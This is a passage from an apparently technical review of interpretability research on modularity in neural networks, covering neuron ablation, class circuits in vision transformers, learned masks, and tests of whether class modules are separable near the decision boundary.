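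These removals do not test whether any neuron is necessary for a class, because every image has its own path and the search uses the correct label. Wang and colleagues found, however, that images of the same class often shared particular neurons at most layers, and that similar classes had similar paths. A more direct test would find the neurons that appear most often in the paths of cat images, remove them on new images, and measure the damage to every class.

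### Broad domains in language models

In all this work on images, removing the neurons tied to one class also harms performance on related classes, so broader categories might separate more cleanly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on text in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

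Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". An MLP neuron's score for a task is

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × (effect of the activation on the answer)

where the last factor is a gradient. A high-scoring neuron must therefore respond to the difference between the prompts and also influence the answer. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

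They then disrupted one task's neurons while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. A supplementary table gives averages of 23.5 and 2.7 points for the six models. Language was the domain that separated most clearly from the others. Disrupting a language task's neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

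The damage is partly a result of how the neurons were disrupted. The disruption gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With mean ablation in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 8.0 points instead of 32.9, still far larger than the 0.6-point drop in other domains.

The separation also depends on how many neurons are counted as tied to each class. The table gives the average overlap in all six models and the accuracy lost in Qwen2.5-32B.

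| Neurons kept per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Chance overlap | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

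At the 5% setting, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. The clean separation therefore holds for a small set of top-ranked neurons and weakens as the set grows. It may have weakened in the same way in the ViT when Pochinkov and colleagues moved from the 50% target to the 80% target. Even at 0.1%, tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. Some of this overlap arises because most domains use the same middle and late layers. But if every task's neurons lay within the same quarter of the layers, chance overlap would rise only to about 0.2%.

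Han and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, showed a weaker division, driven mainly by language. In the second, similarity between the prompts could not fully explain the groups. Neither control used an untrained network, which matters because Pochinkov and colleagues also tested the language model Mistral 7B and again found that trained and untrained versions had related patterns of overlap.

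Broad domains seem to separate better than single image classes, but these experiments cannot establish this because the language models have dozens of times as many neurons as ViT-Base and the score used for them takes a neuron's effect into account. A fairer comparison would apply one method to both broad and narrow categories within the same vision network. Han and colleagues cite a suggestive example from Dobs and colleagues (2022): convolutional networks trained on both faces and objects formed a distinct subnetwork for each. Telling faces apart may need different processing from telling objects apart, whereas telling a pickup from a tow truck mostly needs the same features as telling other vehicles apart.

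### Whether neurons are the right units

Counting shared neurons is informative only if individual neurons are meaningful units, and they may not be. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) on cat images and (1, −1) on truck images. The cat logit is the sum of the two activations, and the truck logit is the first minus the second. Both classes use both neurons, so their Jaccard index is 1, and removing either neuron halves both correct logits. Yet the classes are perfectly separate along two other directions, the sum and the difference of the activations.

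According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. A neuron would then respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. If superposition is widespread, removing a "cat neuron" could also make the network worse at recognizing trucks, even though the two classes share no processing.

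Several studies from 2026 support a return to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blamed much of the earlier confusion on architectural problems and weak tools. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, an early convolutional classifier, almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Later architectural improvements raised the share to 99–100%, with no change in model size or training data.

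Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have more than one job overall, because it could serve different purposes on different inputs. For example, one neuron in their study promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel.

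A model can need many neurons at a time even if each has a clear role. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Some researchers also doubt the larger claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

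One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and was long a standard example of a neuron that combines unrelated concepts. Cammarata now explains it as a detector for a V shape that cats and cars share. Such a neuron detects a single feature but still belongs in the modules of two very different classes, so removing it could impair recognition of both. If these findings carry over to vision transformers, overlap between classes becomes easier to interpret there but no less likely.

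## Finding the parts of a vision transformer that suffice for one class

Removing neurons can show which ones are necessary for recognizing a class, but not which are sufficient. Researchers can find a sufficient part of the network by training a mask on a frozen network, as SeaM does. But the mask can explain the intact network only if it selects parts the network was already using.

### Weights that only one class needs

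In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks on individual weights. They compare neurons to wires because two tasks can send signals through the same neuron while different weights do the computing. Counting shared neurons can therefore overstate how much computation the tasks share.

Their method gives each weight a number l and keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9. At every step it draws random masks from these probabilities. A weight either keeps its full value or becomes zero, so the mask cannot rescale it. The method then adjusts the numbers to reduce

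task loss + α · (sum of l over all weights)

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so only weights that help with the task remain. After training, the mask keeps each weight whose probability is above one half. Csordás and colleagues set α by raising it until a mask for the network's full task began to lose accuracy, then lowering it slightly.

They tested for class-specific weights in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes to find which weights the network used at all, then ten more masks, each without the images of one class. The mask trained without aeroplanes, for example, should drop the weights that the network needs only for aeroplanes. All eleven masks kept the same output weights, so the connections to the aeroplane logit were never removed.

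Removing the weights used exclusively for one class reduced a simple CNN's accuracy on that class by 40–60%, with little loss on the others. In the much deeper ResNet-110, accuracy on the class fell by almost 100%. Without the exclusive weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Removing the exclusive weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. The remaining weights evidently still responded to features that several classes share. Dropout made the simple CNN depend more on exclusive weights, and Filan and colleagues similarly found that it made networks more clusterable.

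The search may exaggerate how exclusive these weights are. The training images included no aeroplanes, so a mask could reduce its loss by lowering the aeroplane logit. It may therefore have removed some weights that also helped other classes, because suppressing aeroplanes reduced the loss more than keeping those weights would have. The experiment still shows that a CNN contains weights whose removal ruins performance on one class and spares the rest.

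To check their masks, Csordás and colleagues trained two for each task of telling a pair of CIFAR-10 classes apart. The two masks had an average Jaccard index of 0.93. They also masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks and left the other layers whole. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, so the masked layers were still producing signals that the intact ones could use, which is a good sign that the masks had not introduced a new computation.

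Another of their experiments shows why a part that suffices for a task may not be the only one that does. They trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers, then removed the hidden weights that a mask had selected for one of the additions. They left the input and output layers intact. The network still got about 90% of those additions right, apparently because it contained other weights that could perform the same addition, as in the OR gates described earlier.

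### Circuits for 100 ImageNet classes

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, searched for class circuits in DeiT-III, a vision transformer the size of ViT-Base. A class circuit is a small set of the network's parts that still reproduces its decision about one class when every other part is replaced by an average. Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, in the original network and in several pruned copies.

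The parts, or nodes, are mostly single activations. Each of the twelve blocks has:

- 768 outputs for each of its two LayerNorms
- 768 outputs of the attention part
- 3,072 neurons in the wide MLP layer
- 768 outputs of the MLP
- 36 nodes for the queries, keys and values of its twelve heads, with one node for each head's whole query, key or value

That makes 6,180 nodes per block and 74,160 in all. Every node outside the circuit takes its average activation at the same token position. The mask gives each node i a number mᵢ, keeps the node if the number is positive, and minimises

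L(m) = average over images of CE(zᵐ(x), y(x)) + λ Σᵢ σ(mᵢ)

Here zᵐ(x) holds two of the masked network's logits, the one for the class and the highest of the other 999. The target y(x) records whether the full network predicts the class, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the full network mistakes an alligator for a log, a good alligator circuit should make the same mistake. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. In the last term, σ is the sigmoid function, so the sum is a smooth approximation of the number of nodes kept, and λ sets the penalty for each.

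Zhang trained each circuit on the training images of its class and an equal number of other images, then tested it on 50 new images of the class and 50 others. The circuits agreed with their networks on about 90% of the test images. Random circuits of the same size agreed on at most 67.9%.

A circuit can always be smaller if it reproduces the network less well, so a fair comparison needs circuits of equal fidelity. Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's κ:

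κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a circuit agrees with its network on 90% of images. If each assigns half of the images to the class, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.80. If each assigns only 20% to the class, they would agree on 68% by chance, and κ is 0.69. Correcting for chance agreement is important for heavily pruned networks, which recognise fewer images of the class.

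For each class, Zhang used the lowest κ among the compared networks' circuits as the target, then removed the lowest-ranked nodes from the other circuits to find the smallest ones that still reached it. The average target was 0.69, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly 15% of the test images. At that level, a class circuit in the original network contained 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,100.

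In the 18 classes where Zhang could make the comparison, doubling λ and training again gave circuits of the same fidelity with 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes. The 15.0% therefore does not measure how much of a transformer a class needs, though it is useful for comparing networks.

### A shared core

Some nodes appear in almost every class circuit. Zhang defines the shared core as the nodes in at least 90% of a network's circuits. In the original network, the core contained 2.66% of all nodes, or about 1,970. Random circuits with the same number of nodes at each location would share only 0.19%, about a fourteenth as many. Because of this matching, uneven use of the layers cannot explain the core's size.

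The core makes up less than a fifth of an average circuit. The rest varies more from class to class, but little of it can be exclusive to one class, because 100 circuits of this size have to overlap. A node outside the core belongs to 13 of the 100 circuits on average. Circuits of related classes, such as two kinds of bird, overlap only slightly more than those of unrelated classes, with a Jaccard index 0.023 higher.

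With so much overlap, a circuit might contain little that is specific to its class. To test this, Zhang pruned 70% of the network's weights in one step, without the retraining that normally follows. Zhang used two pruning methods: Wanda, which removes weights for which the product of weight size and typical input is small, and magnitude pruning, which removes the weights smallest in magnitude. Zhang then restored the removed weights that connect two nodes of a class's circuit and measured how much of the drop in the class's log-probability this reversed.

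Restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over the 100 classes. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the blocks. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits undid at most 42% of the damage, and restoring that number from random sets of nodes undid at most 22%. The class's own circuit undid more damage than each of these controls in at least 98 classes. For alligators, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's circuit brought it back to 92%.

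Because important weights might simply be concentrated in circuits, Zhang also restored weights outside the circuit from the same layers and with similar pruning scores. In the strictest version of this test for Wanda, which matched the number of weights in every layer and score range, restoring the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring outside weights undid 8%. Restoring weights chosen by their estimated importance to the class worked better than any of these controls but undid at most 66%. In DeiT-B, an earlier model of similar design, restoring the class's own circuit undid 80% of the damage from Wanda pruning, while restoring other classes' circuits undid at most 37%.

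Restoring a circuit made other images only 0.1 percentage points more likely to receive the class's label, so the repair did not work by making the network answer "alligator" to everything. But restoring a circuit after Wanda pruning also raised accuracy on those other images by 4.1 points, so each class's circuit also contains weights that help other classes.

Circuits can share a core of nodes and still be specific to their classes because recognising a class depends on combinations of nodes. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 detect edges and fur for every animal, nodes 3 and 4 complete the cat circuit, and nodes 5 and 6 complete the dog circuit. Restoring the dog circuit brings back the weight between 1 and 2, which helps the network recognise cats a little, but it does not bring back the weights from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4, without which the network cannot recognise them. Circuits also share a smaller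 fraction of their weights than of their nodes. If two circuits of equal size share 40% of their nodes, only about 16% of the possible connections within one are also in the other, because both ends of a connection have to be shared.

### More modular weights without smaller circuits

The pruned networks allow a direct comparison of structural and functional modularity in the same vision transformer. Pruned networks usually need finetuning to recover their accuracy, but finetuning itself changes a network, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy with the same settings.

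For each MLP, Zhang built a graph of the absolute weights, divided it into 12 clusters and compared its n-cut with that of 20 shuffled copies. The modularity gap is the average n-cut of the shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the original, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The table shows the original network and two versions pruned with Wanda and finetuned on the labels.

| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
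|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Nodes in the shared core | 2.66% | 2.90% | 3.11% |
| Core size divided by circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| Share of the remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The gap doubled at 70% pruning and almost quadrupled, to 1.03, at 90%, while finetuning alone left it at 0.27. Even at 90% pruning, the gap is modest in absolute terms. With 12 clusters, it means that the share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster is, on average, about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies, compared with about 2 points lower in the original network.

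Most of the increase comes from which weights survived. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54 at 70% pruning, and 0.48 instead of 1.03 at 90%. Pruning also raised the share of clusters with under 1% of a block's nodes from 20% to about 40%, and the n-cut counts these tiny clusters as much as large ones. Together they never held more than 1.5% of the nodes, so some of the added modularity may involve only a small part of the graph.

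Circuits in the pruned networks had slightly more nodes than those in the original. They had about a third as many weights at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network had fewer. Finetuning without pruning increased the average circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning increased it more, by 2.12 points over the original. The shared core also grew a little, so classes became no more separate as the weights became more modular.

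The pruned networks' circuits may be larger partly because ablation damages pruned networks more, so they could need more nodes just to stay accurate during the test. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the nodes with their averages, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks kept about half, and the 90% pruned networks kept almost none. Zhang repeated the circuit comparison on 20 classes, this time replacing nodes with their activations from other images instead of their averages. The circuits of a 70% pruned network were still larger than the original's, but at 90% there was no clear difference. The evidence that pruning doesn't make circuits smaller is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them larger.

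By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that language models trained with sparse weights had circuits with about 16 times fewer edges. Part of the difference comes from the unit counted, since Zhang's circuits also shrank when counted in weights. But the unit does not explain all of it, because Drori's replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. Zhang hypothesises that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation already in place. Training a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

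### When the search invents the circuit

Zhang's extraction method adapts Gao and colleagues' method, and Drori's essay *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows how that method can go wrong. Drori trained small language models on simple stories, then searched for a mask that kept only the nodes needed to complete prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". About 10 nodes were enough. Drori then changed the task so that the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That is not a sensible way to complete the sentences, yet about 30 nodes could do it with over 95% accuracy. Masking had produced a new behaviour without changing the model's weights.

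A circuit can also give the right answers by a different rule than the full model uses. In another task, a prompt names two people and ends with "him" or "her", which refers to the first. Drori trained masks only on prompts that pair a man with a woman, where matching the first person's gender gives the same answer as picking the opposite of the second's. The full model was also right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 searches, 77 found an accurate circuit, but many of these circuits followed only the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender. Some nodes also changed roles. One that normally responded to men's names responded to women's names once the rest of the model was removed.

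These were two-layer models, and Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero. Drori suspects that setting them to their average values would have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task instead of 10. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), both methods give later layers unusual inputs, so a circuit can reflect how the network compensates instead of how it normally works.

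Zhang found that training a circuit can also create behaviour that the full network lacks in vision transformers. Circuits trained on labels learned to give one class's label to images of an unrelated class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes. With randomly assigned labels they stayed near chance, so the masks could create a simple rule but not memorise arbitrary answers. In the 90% pruned network, label-trained circuits recognised their classes better than the full pruned network did (90.4% against 82.6%). Training circuits on the network's own decisions removes the reward for improving on those decisions, but a circuit could still reach them through a different computation.

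LayerNorm is another source of error, since removing nodes usually shrinks its divisor and so amplifies the remaining ones. If a hundred nodes each add a little to the cat logit, a circuit can keep only ten of them, and the amplification can make up much of the difference. When Drori held the divisors at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Zhang tried this too, but some replaced activations varied so much that the calculation overflowed and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. The solution was a clamp that makes each LayerNorm divide by the larger of the full network's value and the masked network's, so signals can shrink but not grow.

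The table shows how three choices changed the apparent effect of pruning on circuit size. Each figure is the difference in circuit size between a 90% pruned network and the original, in percentage points of all nodes. Here the pruned network recovered by learning to copy the original's predictions.

| Choice | Alternative | Zhang's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training images | +6.1 (all images of the class first) | +1.46 (shuffled) |
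| LayerNorm | −2.32 (free to amplify) | +0.29 (clamped) |
| Measure used to match fidelity | −0.53 (raw agreement) | +0.84 (κ) |

The values for LayerNorm and for raw agreement are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so no setting showed a clear reduction. But someone who left LayerNorm free could easily have concluded that pruning makes circuits smaller. The effect is uneven because the original network's circuits depend more on amplification. Without the clamp, their κ fell from 0.78 to 0.63, while κ in the 90% pruned network fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

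The size of the shared core is even more sensitive to how the circuits are found. In the original network, the core contained 2.66% of the nodes under Zhang's main settings and 1.09% when the images were in class order, though the second figure covers only 20 classes. It contained 11.9% when each circuit had to classify images into all 1,000 classes. A circuit with that task must keep whatever the network uses to recognise the other classes, so a large core is almost guaranteed. That version also used different targets, averages and treatment of LayerNorm, so the task may not account for the whole increase. These results are better evidence that a shared core exists than of how large it is.

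Even with identical settings, the search does not always find the same nodes. Two circuits extracted for the same class, with the images in the same order, were about equally large but had a Jaccard index of 0.65. Zhang therefore compares sizes and shares instead of individual nodes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness. A model has it whenever two different circuits both preserve its accuracy to within a small tolerance, and has it strongly if the two barely overlap. Non-uniqueness could also make the shared core look too small. If every class can use a node but the search picks a substitute a fifth of the time, the node will usually miss the 90% threshold.

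### Tracing connections instead of nodes

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for the connections that suffice for a class, without using a learned mask. They studied OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, and a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet. In their graph, a node is a whole attention head or a whole MLP. An edge carries one node's output through the residual stream to a later part of the network. To save computation, all heads in a block share one input node, so a model with twelve blocks of twelve heads has about 2,000 edges.

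Their method is activation patching, which replaces activations from one image with activations from another. Each photograph has a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. To test an edge, the method feeds the receiving part what the sender computed on the copy:

input to v = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ · rᵤ(photograph) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · rᵤ(copy) ]

Here rᵤ is the output of node u, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. If the swap barely changes the class's logit, the method removes the edge from the circuit and keeps the swap in place while it tests the next edge.

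The copy shows the same scene without the object, so later layers receive more natural inputs than averages would give them. The choice of copy also affects which edges the circuit includes. An edge that carries only the blue of the sea behaves the same on both images, so it is left out even if the network uses the sea to recognise ships. Zhang's averages remove background information along with everything else.

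On ViT-Base, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept almost all the accuracy on their class, far more than random sets of edges did. This is weaker evidence than Zhang's because Żukowska and colleagues measured accuracy only on images of that class, which can overstate how well a circuit works.

To see how stable the circuits are, Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 for each class, each from a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers interpret this as real redundancy, in which several overlapping sets of edges can do similar work, and suggest treating a circuit as one draw from a range of possible ones. But the overlap rose steadily as the samples grew from 8 images to 128, so at least some of the disagreement comes from using too few images. The method also tests edges one after another, and an early choice can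 change which later edges seem important.

Classes with more similar meanings had circuits that overlapped more. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many edges, and the revolver circuit was closest to the circuits for two kinds of rifle.

### Whether the circuits are separable

Żukowska and colleagues then merged the circuits for pairs of classes, drawn from a set of ten, and found that the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training. They take this as a sign that the model organises its computation into "separable mechanisms rather than entangled representations".

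The merging test shows that two circuits can operate together without ruining each other's answers, and it makes up for the lack of other classes in the first test. It does not establish that the circuits are separate, because a merged circuit contains everything in either of its parts and could work just as well if the two were almost identical. Another result suggests that classes share edges. In a direct search for circuits that distinguish two classes, most of the edges found also appeared in the circuits of both. This count is generous because it compares each new circuit with every edge found in any earlier run for the class, but shared edges were the majority for every pair.

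Suppressing a circuit gives better evidence of specificity. OpenCLIP sometimes matches harmless photographs to captions with an inserted word for a weapon. Żukowska and colleagues reduced the signals that point towards danger on the edges of the rifle circuit. The error rate fell from 11.7% to 4.9%, and the model remained as good at finding the right captions. Doing the same on random edges lowered the error rate to 8.8%. The rifle circuit therefore carries more of this signal than an arbitrary set of edges, but other edges carry some of it too.

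The two studies report largely similar findings. In both, a small part of a vision transformer can reproduce most of its decisions about a class, related classes share more than unrelated ones, and repeated searches for the same class find different circuits. Zhang's index of 0.65 falls within the range that Żukowska and colleagues report, although the units differ. The studies differ mainly in how they interpret the overlap. Zhang compares it with a random baseline and finds a core that nearly all classes use, while Żukowska and colleagues emphasise that circuits can be combined.

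The choice of units may explain part of the difference. Signals for two classes can pass through the same neuron along different connections, which would count as sharing in Zhang's circuits but as separation in a sufficiently detailed graph of edges. But an edge between a whole attention head and a whole MLP carries 768 numbers, so two classes could share that edge while using different directions within it. A sharper test of separability would switch off only the edges in one class's circuit that are not in the other's, then measure accuracy on both classes.

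## Testing class modules near the decision boundary

The class circuits that Zhang extracted from a vision transformer classified about one in ten test images differently from the full network. Such differences are most likely on close calls, such as a blurry photograph that the network barely classifies as a cat rather than a dog, because a small change inside the network can change the answer. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) built a test for class modules around such inputs. A language transformer passed the test on one of two tasks, while both vision networks, a CNN and a vision transformer, failed.

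### Disagreements that accuracy hides

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each is right on 90% of images but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20%. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) measured the disagreement between pruned and unpruned versions of BERT, a language transformer. Each version was trained 30 times from different starting points, and the majority answers were compared. Removing half the weights caused a tolerable loss of accuracy in most cases, but it changed the answers on 9–13% of film reviews and 5–26% of sentence pairs in a reasoning task, depending on the pruning method. These networks also trained after pruning, so the figures may not carry over to modules with frozen weights.

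The decision boundary is the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. The logit margin measures how clearly one class wins:

logit margin = highest logit − second-highest logit

Suppose a network gives one image logits of 5.0 for cat and 4.8 for dog, and gives another image 9 and 2. If removing some neurons lowers both cat logits by 0.3, the network's prediction changes to dog for the first image but stays cat for the second. In general, if no logit moves by more than e, only inputs with a margin (the gap between the top two logits) of 2e or less can change class.

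### A criterion with four parts

Lee and colleagues compare the modules with the original network on close calls, and they also limit the modules' size and overlap:

- The test inputs are the 20% on which the original network has the smallest margins.
- Working together, the modules may disagree with the original network on at most 10% of those inputs.
- No two modules may have a Jaccard index above 0.5.
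- Every module must leave out at least 30% of the network's units.

The last two conditions exclude a full copy of the network for each class, and the limit on disagreement excludes small random fragments. The general definition doesn't specify any of the four numbers, and the values given here are for the experiments.

The first theorem extends the result from close calls to all inputs. Let ε be the largest permitted share of disagreements among inputs near the boundary. Let δ be the share of all inputs that lie away from the boundary and still get a different answer. Then

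overall disagreement ≤ ε + δ

The proof adds the two kinds of disagreement. When 20% of all inputs count as near the boundary, the bound tightens to 0.2ε + δ. But the theorem takes δ as given, and the criterion doesn't measure it. Lee and colleagues report neither the disagreement on the other 80% of inputs nor the modules' overall accuracy.

The size of δ may depend on how the network is changed. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) used several methods to compress a text model with 421 million weights, and counted the decisions that changed. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, a randomly chosen changed decision had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen unchanged one 91% of the time. For rounding, a linear formula based on margins also predicted the share of changed decisions to within 1.1 percentage points. When they removed layers, units or individual weights, the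 formula was off by up to 9 points. Building a class module also means removing units, so the module could disagree with the original network even on decisions with large margins.

### The SAVED procedure

To look for modules that meet the criterion, Lee and colleagues use a procedure called SAVED, short for Semantic-Aware Verification-Driven Decomposition:

1. Make one copy of the trained network for each class. The cat copy outputs the cat logit and the highest of the other logits. To classify an image, take the cat logit from the cat copy, the dog logit from the dog copy and so on, and choose the highest. At this stage, the answers are the same as the original network's.
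2. Create inputs close to the boundary. Starting from an ordinary image, change the pixels in small steps until the network gives a different answer. This image may lie well past the boundary, so average it with the original, keep the half of the gap in which the answer changes, and repeat. Ten rounds shrink the gap about a thousandfold.
3. Learn a mask for each copy, using both the ordinary inputs and the new ones. The weights stay frozen. Training adjusts one number per neuron, or per channel in a CNN, to reduce the classification error and the number of units kept. By default, each mask keeps half the units.
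4. Recombine the modules and check them against the criterion.

Averaging two sentences word by word would make no sense, so for BERT the second step presumably works on the vectors that represent the words.

Lee and colleagues describe separation between modules as a goal of the third step, but the algorithm in their paper learns each mask independently. Its loss has no term that compares the masks of different classes.

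### One pass

Lee and colleagues tested a small BERT on DBPedia-14, a set of texts in 14 classes such as companies, plants and films, and on AG News, a set of texts in four news topics. They tested ResNet-34 and DeiT-small on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they used two existing pruning methods on DBPedia-14: Wanda, which Zhang also used, and MI pruning, which ranks neurons by how much information their activations contain about the labels.

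| Network and task | How they chose what to keep | Disagreement on close calls | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | learned neuron masks | 0.052 | 0.363 | pass |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | learned neuron masks, starting from weight size | 0.127 | 0.922 | fail |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | Wanda, individual weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | fail |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | Wanda, whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 | fail |
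| BERT, DBPedia-14 | MI pruning, whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 | fail |
| BERT, AG News | learned neuron masks | 0.213 | 0.395 | fail |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | learned channel masks | above 0.1 | at most 0.5 | fail |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | learned neuron masks | above 0.1 | at most 0.5 | fail |

The row for individual weights shows that BERT can do this task without half of its weights. Wanda kept nearly the same half for every class, and the pruned network matched the original on 99% of close calls. Agreement on close calls therefore doesn't require class-specific parts. Removing whole neurons is a harder test, because keeping half the neurons leaves only about a quarter of the weights.

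The 14 DBPedia-14 modules passed the test as a group. When they were tested separately, the best module disagreed with the original model on 1.7% of inputs near the decision boundary, the median module on 6.8% and the worst on 50.7%. The other modules can compensate for a bad one when all 14 are used together, but an engineer who extracted only the worst module would get unreliable answers on these inputs.

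Lee and colleagues also tabulated how often the original network and the modules assigned each class to texts of each true class. The total difference between the two tables was 0.070, below the limit of 0.2 from their second theorem, and they count this as additional evidence. But each changed answer moves one text from one cell to another, so the total difference cannot exceed twice the disagreement, which is 0.104 here. Any modules that pass the disagreement test will therefore pass this one too.

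Lee and colleagues report only whether each condition held for the vision networks, not the amount of disagreement or overlap. Disagreement with the original network was lower for DeiT than for ResNet, but it is unclear whether DeiT missed the 10% limit narrowly or by a lot. Masking individual weights could bring DeiT's disagreement below the limit, but only with almost complete overlap. Lee and colleagues list Pan and Rajan's method for CNNs among their comparisons but give no results for it. The public archive for *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) contains code and saved models that might be enough to compute the missing figures.

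### Overlap between random halves

Two random masks that each keep half the neurons have an expected Jaccard index of 1/3, by the chance-overlap formula. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14, 0.363, is barely higher. The two most similar modules share 53% of their neurons, compared with 50% by chance. The limit of 0.5 would allow them to share 67%, and random masks would typically stay within that limit as long as they kept less than two thirds of the neurons.

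The Jaccard index of 0.363 is the highest among 91 pairs of modules, so the average pair may overlap no more than expected by chance, or slightly less. It cannot overlap much less, because if 14 modules each keep half the neurons, the average neuron belongs to seven of them, and the average Jaccard index is at least 0.30 for any arrangement of the masks. Completely separate modules could keep at most 7% of the network each, so they were impossible in this experiment, which kept half the network in every module.

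The overlap also depends on how the search starts. With the same network and training method, it was 0.363 when every neuron started with an equal chance of staying and 0.922 when the starting values were based on the size of the weights. If many neurons are interchangeable, small random differences in training could decide which ones each mask keeps, and overlap would be near chance.

The learned masks do better than the other methods that remove whole units, with 5% disagreement on DBPedia-14 compared with 35% and 38%. This shows that the search found useful neurons, but not that those neurons are specific to a class. Lee and colleagues don't report results for random masks or for masks swapped between modules, for example when the plant logit comes from a network with the film mask. If swapped masks worked about as well, the low overlap would suggest redundancy rather than separate parts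 for each class.

### Architecture or task

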